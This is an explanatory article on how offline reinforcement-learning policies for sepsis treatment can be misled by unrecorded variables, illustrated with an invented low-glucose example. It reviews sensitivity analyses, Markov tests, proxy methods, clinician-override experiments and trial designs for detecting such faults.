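None of the four hazard rules would catch the simulated policy that stops treatment at low glucose. The patient's blood pressure is normal, so rules A and C don't apply, and stopping treatment cannot be an overdose. An auditor would need a new rule, such as "do not stop all treatment while glucose is below 70 mg/dL".

An auditor who has the glucose readings can easily check the rule, even though the policy lacks them. In the invented ward of 1,000 patients from the theory section, the learned policy stops treatment for everyone, including all 100 patients with low glucose, while the clinicians stopped it for 5 of those 100. Comparing these counts would reveal the fault immediately, but an auditor with only the policy's own data could not calculate either one.

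Adding the rule to the reward would do much less. The clinicians stopped treatment in 860 patients, and only 5 of them had low glucose. Festor and colleagues' 30-point penalty is equivalent to 0.3 on the example's scale, where death scores −1. Because the algorithm cannot tell the 860 patients apart, the penalty is averaged over all of them and lowers the score for stopping only from 0.988 to 0.987. That is still above the 0.85 for continuing, so the policy would not change. Changing it would take a penalty of about 24, which is 24 times the penalty for a death, and the policy would then continue treatment for all 1,000 patients because it still could not tell them apart. The penalty has less effect when clinicians are careful, because it applies only to the mistakes they made.

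A hard rule could work at the bedside because clinicians treating sepsis already measure glucose. It would block the recommendation to stop care for the 100 patients without affecting the other 900. But a hospital that can supply glucose readings to the rule can usually supply them to the policy too.

The usual stress test would be of little use here. Glucose is not an input, so the recommendation stays the same however far the auditor lowers a patient's glucose, which is a perfect result by the standard of the creatinine test. Whether an unchanged dose is reassuring or alarming depends on whether the measurement should affect the dose, and someone has to decide that before running the test.

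For this reason, clinicians should write the rules from what they would check at the bedside, before they see the policy's list of variables. If they name a measurement that the policy lacks, the auditors have found a possible hidden variable before counting any decisions. The full chart may contain the readings needed to test it. Neither method can check a rule about something nobody recorded, such as a nurse's impression that a patient with normal vital signs looks unwell.

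## Statistical checks for a missing variable

Researchers can estimate how much damage an unrecorded variable could do even if they don't know what it is. In a sensitivity analysis, they guess how strongly the variable influenced the clinicians, then calculate the worst result consistent with the records. They can also look for traces of the variable in patients' histories, related measurements or data from elsewhere.

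### How strong the hidden variable would have to be

A common choice is the marginal sensitivity model, which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) traces to a 2006 paper by Tan. It works with odds. If clinicians choose a treatment with probability $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. The model assumes that knowing the hidden variable as well as the state would change these odds by at most a factor $\Lambda$ in either direction:

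$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\le\frac{\text{odds of the treatment, given the state and the hidden variable}}{\text{odds of the treatment, given the state alone}}\le\Lambda$$

With $\Lambda=1$, the hidden variable had no influence on the clinicians. With $\Lambda=2$, it could have doubled or halved the odds.

Let $\pi$ be the share of patients in some state who received the treatment. An unbiased estimate would weight each treated patient by $\pi$ divided by the probability of treatment given both the state and the hidden variable. Nobody can calculate that weight without the hidden variable, but the limit on the odds keeps it between $\pi+(1-\pi)/\Lambda$ and $\pi+\Lambda(1-\pi)$. The worst case gives the largest weight to the patients who died.

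In the glucose example from the theory section, clinicians stopped treatment in 860 of the 1,000 patients with normal visible signs, and 5 of those 860 (0.58%) died. With $\Lambda=2$, the largest weight is $0.86+2(0.14)=1.14$, so the worst-case death rate is 0.66%. If clinicians stopped treatment in all 1,000 patients, the true rate would be 10%.

| $\Lambda$ | Worst-case death rate after stopping | Worst-case score of stopping |
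|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58% | 0.988 |
| 2 | 0.66% | 0.987 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.974 |
| 86 | 7.5% | 0.85 |
| 117 | 10% | 0.80 |

The worst-case estimate reaches the true value only at $\Lambda=117$. The odds of stopping care were 0.86/0.14, or about 6.1, for all patients with normal visible signs and 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, for those with low glucose. The first odds are about 117 times the second.

Stopping scores better than the clinicians' average of 0.969 until $\Lambda$ reaches about 13, and better than continuing, which scores 0.85, until $\Lambda$ reaches 86. In *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest that a policy is "very robust" if it stays better than the baseline up to a $\Lambda$ such as 10. The stopping rule meets that standard even though it would kill 100 of every 1,000 patients.

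The analysis can only reweight deaths in the records, and there are few of these when clinicians are careful. If the clinicians had never stopped treatment at low glucose, the records would contain no deaths after stopping, and the worst-case death rate would be zero no matter how large $\Lambda$ was.

Sensitivity analysis works much better in the severity example, where a life-saving vasopressor looks harmful because 42% of treated patients in the records died, compared with 18% of untreated ones. At $\Lambda=2.35$, the worst-case death rate without the drug and the best-case death rate with it are both about 31%, so the records no longer support withholding it. The true $\Lambda$ is 7.4, but a team could assume a much lower value and still see the problem. Eighty of the 450 untreated patients died, so there are plenty of deaths to reweight.

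No choice of $\Lambda$ fixes state aliasing. If continuing has a value of only 0.70, a sensitivity analysis would correctly favor stopping for everyone, and the 100 patients with low glucose would still die.

### Bounds with no limit on the confounding

An analyst can also calculate a range for the death rate without guessing the missing outcomes. In the glucose example, 140 patients continued treatment, and the records don't show how many of them would have died if it had stopped. The death rate from stopping for everyone is therefore between 5 per 1,000, if none of them would have died, and 145 per 1,000, if all of them would have. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), a thesis, credits bounds of this kind to Manski (1990) and notes that they can be conservative.

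The bound is a useful warning here. The worst-case score, 0.71, is below the 0.85 for continuing, so the records do not justify stopping. But the bound would be the same in the second invented ward, where no variable is hidden and stopping is right. It also widens quickly over a long stay. If 86% of patients match the rule at each step, independently of earlier steps, only 22% match it for ten steps, and the outcomes the other 78% would have had under the rule are unknown.

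*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) tests simulators using causal bounds that hold under any amount of confounding. A simulator is wrong if its prediction falls outside these bounds, but a prediction inside them may also be wrong. The paper compares predictions from the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source model of human physiology, with data from 11,677 sepsis stays in MIMIC-III. In the glucose example, the learned model predicts a death rate of 0.58%, which lies between the bounds of 0.5% and 14.5%, so this check would not reject it.

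### Choosing the limit

Analysts cannot determine $\Lambda$ from the records. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* leaves policymakers to choose it based on how much confounding they believe there is. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prefer to calibrate it. They hide each recorded variable in turn, predict the clinicians' treatments without it, and measure how much the predicted odds of treatment change. An analyst can then argue that no hidden variable is likely to matter more than the most important recorded one.

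In their sepsis data from MIMIC-III, this gave 1.42 at the 90th percentile of the changes and 2.48 at the 99th. Neither value would have shown that the low-glucose rule was unsafe. At 2.48, the worst-case death rate in the glucose example is 0.70%.

Percentiles can also miss a variable that decides treatment for only a few patients. Suppose a team at another hospital had glucose records and left them out of the analysis as a calibration exercise. Omitting them would change the odds of stopping by a factor of 3.1 for the 900 patients with normal glucose and 117 for the 100 with low glucose. The median is 3.1 and the maximum is 117, so the team's conclusion would depend on which it reported.

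Lally and colleagues instead calibrated a limit on how far a hidden variable can change patients' responses to treatment. In the sepsis simulator with diabetes hidden, they removed each vital sign in turn and used the largest resulting change as the limit for diabetes. They then chose better treatment for recorded stays, assuming the worst case within that limit.

| | Predicted worst-case gain | Actual gain in the full simulator |
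|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Patients without diabetes | −0.5 | 5.0 |

The predictions were cautious, as intended, and on average the policies improved on the recorded care. But there were only ten stays of each kind, and the gains varied between stays by more than the average gain. The test also favors the method, because glucose and the other vital signs probably matter more in this simulator than diabetes does.

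### When every decision may be confounded

Small biases multiply over a hospital stay with many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show this in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* with an example in which treatment has no effect. Half the patients have a hidden trait that guarantees a good outcome, and clinicians choose one treatment slightly more often for these patients.

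Their limit, $\Gamma$, compares the odds of treatment between two values of the hidden variable, whereas $\Lambda$ compares one value with the overall odds. In the glucose example, $\Gamma=361$. With $\Gamma=2$, clinicians treat patients with the trait 59% of the time and other patients 41% of the time. Among patients treated at a single step, 59% do well. Among those treated at ten steps in a row, 97% do well, but the true figure is 50%, and data from more patients would not correct the error.

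Bounds that allow for unmeasured confounding at every step soon become too wide to use, so Namkoong and colleagues assume that it affects only one known decision. They chose the first antibiotic decision in sepsis after an emergency physician told them that unrecorded factors often affect it. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis. They assume that clinicians then follow protocols based on recorded signs.

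In the sepsis simulator, they compared giving antibiotics at the start with withholding them. They generated records with $\Gamma=5$ and raised the assumed $\Gamma$ until the bounds for the two policies met. Their method showed that antibiotics were better up to an assumed $\Gamma$ of 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides each patient's weighted outcome by $\Gamma$, stopped separating the two policies at 1.75.

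That experiment shows that the method can confirm a correct conclusion. A second experiment, which simulated autistic children who speak very little, tested the method on a wrong one. When the records had confounding of strength $\Gamma=2$, ordinary off-policy evaluation rated the worse of two therapy plans higher. The new bounds showed that confounding this strong could explain that plan's entire apparent advantage.

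The restriction to one confounded decision doesn't fit low glucose. The patient Oberst and Sontag examined had low glucose at several steps, and clinicians could respond each time. Namkoong and colleagues say that extending the method to even a handful of confounded decisions would need a new approach.

### Learning a policy for the worst case

Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow confounding at every step but assume it is memoryless, meaning that once the current visible state is known, the hidden variable is unrelated to anything earlier. Brief distress that a clinician notices but doesn't record might meet this assumption, while a patient's socioeconomic status would not. In a simple linear model, the assumption keeps the worst-case error roughly proportional to the number of steps if disturbances in the patient's condition die away. If the disturbances grow, the error can still rise exponentially.

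Their method modifies fitted Q-iteration, which works backwards from the last time step. At each step, the ordinary version predicts a patient's future reward from the state and the treatment, assuming the best treatment afterwards, and chooses the treatment with the highest prediction. The robust version replaces the average prediction with

$$\alpha\,\bar Y+(1-\alpha)\,\bar Y_{\text{worst}},\qquad \alpha=\pi+\frac{1-\pi}{\Lambda},$$

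where $\bar Y$ is the average result and $\bar Y_{\text{worst}}$ is the average among the worst $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of results.

In the glucose example with $\Lambda=2$, $\alpha$ for stopping is 0.93. The average result is 0.988, and the worst third of results, which includes all five deaths, averages 0.965. The robust value is therefore 0.987, as in the table above, and the policy still stops treatment. The penalty is small because clinicians usually chose to stop and few of those patients died.

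In a simulation with a hidden variable that made aggressive treatment help some patients and harm others, ordinary fitted Q-iteration always chose aggressive treatment and scored −2.34. Always giving moderate treatment would have scored 0. With $\Lambda=4$, about twice the true value, the robust version scored −1.82, or −1.57 when the state included the previous step. It therefore helped even though the hidden variable persisted between steps, which breaks the memoryless assumption, but it recovered at most about a third of the loss.

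Bruns-Smith and Zhou also applied the method to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, using the first 72 hours after onset and 25 dose combinations. As they raised $\Lambda$ from 1 to 2.5, the policy left fewer patients untreated, gave fewer patients fluids alone and used more vasopressors. Critics worried about undertreatment would favor this change, but it does not show that patients would do better, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou say the case study is not a medical analysis.

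Worst-case values are also hard to estimate. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) evaluated a potentially risky policy in a sepsis simulator with three estimators. Two gave lower values as $\Lambda$ rose from 1 to 4. The third estimator's value rose from 0.386 to 0.534 as $\Lambda$ went from 1 to 2, then fell to 0.287. That rise must be estimation error, because a larger $\Lambda$ widens the range of possibilities and so cannot improve the true worst case.

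### Testing whether the recorded state is complete

If a hidden variable lasts for several steps, the patient's history contains information about it. If the recorded state satisfies the Markov assumption, earlier measurements and treatments should not improve a forecast made from the current ones. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) develop a statistical test based on this in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*.

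The test trains one model to predict the next state from the current state and treatment, and another to predict the previous state and treatment from the current ones. If the current state is complete, the two models' errors are unrelated, so a relationship between them means the past contains information about the future that the current state lacks. The test assumes that the clinicians' policy stays fixed and depends on the current state, and that the models' predictions become accurate quickly enough as the data grow.

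Shi and colleagues tried the test on a game in which a tiger hides behind one of two doors and the player hears its position correctly 70% of the time. At a 10% significance level, the test detected the missing information in well over half of the simulated datasets in almost all settings. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended level.

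They also tested eight weeks of hourly data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The test rejected states with one, two or three hours of history and accepted states with four. The policy learned with four hours of history had the highest estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. The policy learned with eight hours scored −54.9, which is too close to establish from six patients that four hours is best.

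A Markov test could catch the low-glucose rule if low glucose persists. Suppose the 140 patients who continued treatment in the glucose example reach the next step with the same glucose levels and normal visible signs. The clinicians again stop treatment in 95% of those with normal glucose and 5% of those with low glucose. They stop it in about 48 patients, and about 5 of them die. The death rate is 10%, compared with 0.58% at the first step for patients with the same visible state whose treatment was also stopped. With enough patients, the test should detect this difference.

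If glucose instead changed at random from step to step, the death rate after stopping would be 0.58% at both steps, and the test would not detect the missing variable. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove more generally that, under conditions that exclude coincidental cancellations, the recorded state passes a Markov test exactly when the hidden confounder is memoryless. A pass is therefore evidence against a hidden variable that persists across steps, but not against one that changes at random at each step.

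Failed tests are common. Using a simpler regression test, Bruns-Smith and Zhou found that data from the previous time step improved forecasts for sepsis patients at 13 of 17 steps, and data from two steps back improved them at 8 of 16. A failure doesn't identify the cause, since the state might lack glucose or only the last vasopressor dose.

When the test fails, teams usually add history until it passes. This can supply the missing dose, but it also gives the policy the clinicians' earlier decisions, which are the misleading clue described in the theory section. Each extra step of history leaves fewer comparable patients. If the test fails and a team suspects a lasting hidden variable, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their own robust method and recommend collecting better measurements or using models designed for hidden states.

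### Proxies for the hidden variable

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists proxies, instruments and mediators among the alternatives when adjusting for the recorded variables cannot remove the bias. A proxy is a recorded variable related to the hidden one. Suppose that, in the glucose example, nurses' notes mention sweating in 60% of patients with low glucose and 10% of the others, regardless of the treatment clinicians choose.

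Give each patient a score of 1.8 if the notes mention sweating and −0.2 if they don't. The average score is $0.6(1.8)+0.4(-0.2)=1$ among patients with low glucose and $0.1(1.8)+0.9(-0.2)=0$ among the others. These averages equal the two groups' death rates after stopping treatment. The notes mention sweating in 15% of all 1,000 patients, so the average score in the whole ward is

$$0.15(1.8)+0.85(-0.2)=0.10,$$

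which is the true death rate of 10%, obtained without any glucose readings.

Statisticians call such a scoring rule a bridge function. To find the two scores without glucose measurements, an analyst needs a second proxy that is related to sweating and death only through glucose, such as whether the patient missed a meal. Among patients whose treatment clinicians stopped, the average score must equal the death rate both in those who missed a meal and in those who did not, which gives two equations for the two scores.

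If sweating were equally common at low and normal glucose, no pair of scores would work. The proxies must carry enough information about the hidden variable, a requirement called completeness, which Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe as unverifiable. They also warn that these methods are statistically difficult. In the glucose example, the estimate depends entirely on the five patients with low glucose whose treatment clinicians stopped. The method could expose the rule in principle, but with 1,000 patients the estimate would be very unreliable.

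Over a sequence of decisions, earlier and later observations can sometimes serve as the proxies. Bennett and Kallus tested such a method in the sepsis simulator in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*. They gave each patient a 20% chance of having their diabetes status replaced by "no diabetes". Because they started patients evenly across the simulator's states, half of which include diabetes, only about 10% of patients had a wrong entry. That is a much milder problem than losing glucose and diabetes status for everyone. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their proxy method earned 65% more reward under confounding, but they tested it on benchmark problems they had designed.

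### Trials and records from other hospitals

Randomised data would quickly expose the confounding in the glucose example. If a trial assigned 100 patients to stop treatment, about 10 would die, compared with fewer than one predicted from the records. This result would also show that $\Lambda$ must be at least 117. However, running that trial without monitoring glucose would be unethical, and a trial that compares only average results cannot reveal state aliasing.

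Records from a second hospital are easier to get, but they help only if its clinicians respond differently to the hidden variable. Suppose the second hospital has the same mix of patients and its clinicians also stop treatment in 5% of patients with low glucose. Its records will show the same misleading 0.58% death rate, so comparing the two hospitals won't reveal the error. If its clinicians miss low glucose half the time, 50 of the 905 patients whose treatment they stop will die, or 5.5%. A gap that large is a reason to investigate how the hospitals differ, though a difference in their patients could also cause it.

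The AI Clinician's high score in records from other American hospitals was weak evidence against confounding. Clinicians in most hospitals give more treatment to sicker patients, so the same bias can appear in all their records.

Ren and Liao tested their Decision Transformer on MIMIC-IV without retraining it. The test therefore shows that a fault learned from one set of patients persists when the model is applied to others, but not whether training on MIMIC-IV would produce the same fault. Retraining on records from a hospital with different end-of-life practices would better test their comfort-care explanation.

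Liao and colleagues propose a way to combine records from several places when no single dataset is sufficient. The method is based on transportability, which means using only the parts of each source that should hold in the target hospital. Suppose a second hospital recorded glucose, and 20% of its patients had low readings. If everyone there stopped treatment, 20% would die, but the correct figure for the first hospital is 10%. If stopping treatment is equally dangerous at low glucose in both places, the analyst can get the correct figure by combining the second hospital's death rate at each glucose level with the first hospital's 10% share of low readings.

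Liao and colleagues extend this to cases where every source has hidden confounding. Their method uses proxies, instruments and negative controls, which are variables that should appear unaffected by treatment, or appear not to affect the outcome, unless there is confounding. They estimate bridge functions from the combined data, then choose the policy with the best worst-case value within the remaining statistical uncertainty. For the simplest single-decision version, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of data. The version for sequences of treatments assumes Gaussian noise and linear models. Numerical experiments support the approach.

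An analyst needs medical knowledge to draw a diagram of which variables affect which others, mark the relationships that may differ between hospitals, and find suitable proxies or instruments. The data must also satisfy completeness and include enough examples of the treatments in question. Liao and colleagues mention comfort care as clinical context that records may omit. The method could work for the low-glucose rule if one hospital had recorded glucose or good proxies for it, but someone would first have to suspect that glucose, or something like it, was missing.

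## Experiments with clinicians and the step to bedside trials

Even if a flawed policy passes every offline check, a clinician can still reject its advice. This safeguard looks promising for low glucose because clinicians can see the glucose reading, which the policy lacks. Several experiments have tested what clinicians do when a computer's advice conflicts with their own judgement.

### How dose advice changes prescriptions

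In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to use a computer to prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients each. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with the AI Clinician's dose, and some with that dose and a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

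The AI's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour and vasopressor prescriptions by 0.05 µg/kg/min, compared with those of doctors who had no advice. Seeing other doctors' doses had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice made almost no difference, and doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the advice more closely. The study counted shifts in either direction and had no standard for the right dose, so it does not show whether the advice would have benefited patients.

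In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had 24 clinicians think aloud while using the AI Clinician's recommendations. One group ignored the advice, and according to Healthcare in Europe they had mostly decided before looking at it. A second group accepted at least part of every recommendation, and a third accepted or rejected each one as a whole. A fourth group "negotiated", following one part of a recommendation while changing or delaying another.

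Clinicians who negotiate with a policy, accepting only part of its recommendation, can give a treatment that neither they nor the policy would have chosen. For example, a clinician who accepts the AI Clinician's lower fluid dose but not its higher vasopressor dose gives less treatment overall than either plan called for. Off-policy evaluation does not cover this combination, because it assumes that clinicians follow the policy exactly.

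### Planted unsafe doses

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the safeguard in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 physicians in a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribing doses for each and then seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme over- or underdoses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

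The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. Including physicians who asked for a second opinion raises the first figure to 92%, but that count is generous because physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice.

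Even a 92% rejection rate might not be enough. In the invented ward from the theory section, clinicians without advice mistakenly stopped treatment in 5 of the 100 patients with low glucose. If a policy recommends stopping for all 100, 17 patients die if clinicians reject 83% of those recommendations, and 8 die if they reject 92%. Clinicians would have to reject at least 95% for the policy to do no additional harm to these patients.

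Low glucose is probably also harder to catch than the planted errors, one of which was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Advice to stop treatment looks reasonable when only the glucose reading contradicts it. Eye tracking of 19 of the physicians showed that they looked at the AI screen 37% more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but did not look more at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. A physician who overlooked a low glucose reading the first time might therefore not go back and find it.

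Some features of the experiment probably made physicians more alert than they would be at work. They chose their own doses before seeing the advice, had no other patients to attend to, and received an unsafe recommendation in one case out of three. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem. Colleagues can also persuade physicians to accept unsafe advice. When the nurse in the experiment argued for the unsafe dose, 2 of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and allowed it.

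Physicians also stopped many safe recommendations, so their objections would be hard to use as a warning signal. If 1 recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe recommendations as in the simulation, only about 1 in 36 of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. Festor and colleagues note a related problem, that a policy that improves on current practice must sometimes disagree with clinicians, who then have to tell a better idea from a dangerous one, possibly without an explanation.

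### Difficult cases and an unreliable adviser

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* describes a 2025 randomised experiment with 228 American critical-care physicians and six difficult sepsis cases. For each patient, the AI adviser found the 100 most similar recorded patients, calculated the mortality under each treatment they had received, and recommended the treatment with the lowest mortality. It was not a reinforcement-learning policy.

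Like the counted models, this method is open to confounding that can make stopping treatment look safest. The paper's example screen shows a recommendation to stop intravenous fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors.

On 6,928 recorded patients, the adviser scored higher than the clinicians under weighted importance sampling. The advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and in those whose plausible treatments differed widely. The researchers used these criteria, in part, to choose difficult cases for the experiment. Five specialists rated every possible treatment for each case without seeing the AI's advice, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

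| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice changed decision quality significantly compared with no advice. The apparent improvement in the 56.3% result was smaller, and also not significant, in the preregistered analysis, which used the full rating scale.

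Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Many physicians moved only part of the way towards a poor recommendation, choosing a treatment one step from it, and this seems to have protected decision quality. With only six cases, this result may depend on where the best treatment happened to be. A partial move towards stopping all care would not necessarily help a patient with low glucose.

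The researchers gave the physicians examination and imaging findings from the patients' notes, which the adviser lacked. One case described a man with metastatic cancer who had refused resuscitation and intubation but otherwise wanted aggressive treatment. The adviser's listed inputs don't include such preferences. In another case, the blood chemistry results were still pending, so a physician would have had no laboratory glucose reading either.

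Ten participants wrote that they needed to know which clinical features the AI used. They saw on the screen only that the AI compared patients with a similar presentation, current status and severity, so a physician could easily assume that it took everything important into account. A line stating that the recommendation does not account for glucose would be easy to add, but the experiment did not test such a warning.

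### A rule for starting vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin to noradrenaline. They tested the rule on records from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

The rule would have started vasopressin in more of these patients than clinicians did (87% versus 31%), and at a lower noradrenaline dose. It scored better than clinicians' care under weighted importance sampling, and the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). But the study was retrospective, so no clinician had used the rule to treat these patients.

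To measure how easily hidden confounding could explain the result, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46. The E-value is the smallest strength of association, with both treatment and outcome, that a hidden variable would need to explain away the whole effect:

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Here $RR$ is a risk ratio above 1. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, a standard approximation for $RR$ is the square root of the odds ratio, inverted first if it is below 1. An odds ratio of 0.81 gives $RR=\sqrt{1/0.81}=1.11$ and $E=1.46$. The upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives $E=1.27$. A hidden variable could remove the statistical significance if it raised the risk of death by 27% and were 27% more common when care departed from the rule.

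Several unrecorded variables could plausibly be that strong. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon clinicians drained or removed it. The Bottom Line also lists heart ultrasound, the response to fluid, and capillary refill time, a quick bedside check of blood flow to the skin, as missing. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could itself improve survival.

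Unrecorded severity could bias the result either way. Sicker patients are more likely to receive vasopressin early and to die, which makes the rule look worse. But hours when the rule recommends waiting and the clinician waits also count as matches, and these probably occur when illness is milder, which makes the rule look better.

The researchers also checked whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block, and found no clear association. This result is weak reassurance, because unrecorded severity would hardly affect whether a patient died in an odd or even block. A second check is more informative. It found no clear association between mortality and following an arbitrary rule that started vasopressin two hours after shock began.

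The result also depended on modelling choices. The association with mortality was no longer significant when the model used two-hour steps, a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, or equal weights for the parts of the reward. The original reward gave one point for each hour survived and subtracted 20 for death. As The Bottom Line points out, a patient who left intensive care alive after 24 hours would score the same on these two terms as one who died there after 44.

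### From records to patients

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy as a ladder with six rungs. OVISS had reached the fourth.

| Rung | What it should establish | OVISS |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The decision problem is clinically realistic | One clear decision, but a debatable reward |
| Identification | The records can support the comparison | Likely confounders missing |
| Estimation | The policy should improve outcomes | Two methods favour the rule |
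| Stress testing | The result survives plausible changes | Similar results by age, sex and race, but sensitive to modelling choices |
| Prospective study | The policy helps when clinicians use it | Not tested |
| Lifecycle monitoring | The benefit lasts after deployment | Not tested |

Zhao asks researchers to state the highest level of evidence they have reached, so that readers do not mistake a retrospective estimate for evidence of better care. Prospective studies should also record when clinicians override the policy, because the care patients receive depends on both the clinician and the policy.

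Reinforcement learning has reached patients outside sepsis care. Festor and colleagues cite a 2023 proof-of-concept trial in type 2 diabetes, and Zhao describes randomised studies of health messages on phones. Sepsis policies have moved more slowly. Nagendran and colleagues described a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician as ongoing in 2023. In April 2026, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues wrote in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that no AI system for recommending sepsis treatment had entered clinical practice, because of concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts make decisions.

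*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a "Clinician Turing Test" planned before patient use. In it, 350 clinicians will read written cases of sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, and try to distinguish an AI's treatment plans from those of real clinicians. If they can't, the researchers would treat that as a strong early sign of safety. The test could expose bizarre doses, but the low-glucose rule might pass. Clinicians in the invented ward also stopped treatment in 86% of patients with normal visible signs, so the rule's advice would look human unless the written case included a low glucose reading.

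A silent trial would be more likely to expose the rule. The policy runs on live patient data while clinicians treat as usual without seeing its recommendations. When clinicians continue a treatment that the policy would have stopped, researchers could ask them why within hours. Their answers could include information that never enters a chart. Comparing outcomes would still be confounded, as it was in the old records, because clinicians choose every treatment.

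A randomised trial could measure whether the policy's advice changes survival, but average mortality is a poor way to detect a rare failure. In the invented ward, a policy caused 12 extra deaths per 1,000 patients when clinicians rejected 83% of its bad advice. If 20% of patients would die without the policy's advice, a trial would need about 18,000 patients in each group to detect a rise to 21.2% with 80% power. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* calls for prospective studies with safety-focused endpoints. For this rule, a suitable endpoint would be the number of times clinicians stopped treatment while a patient's glucose was dangerously low. A much smaller trial could compare that number between groups.
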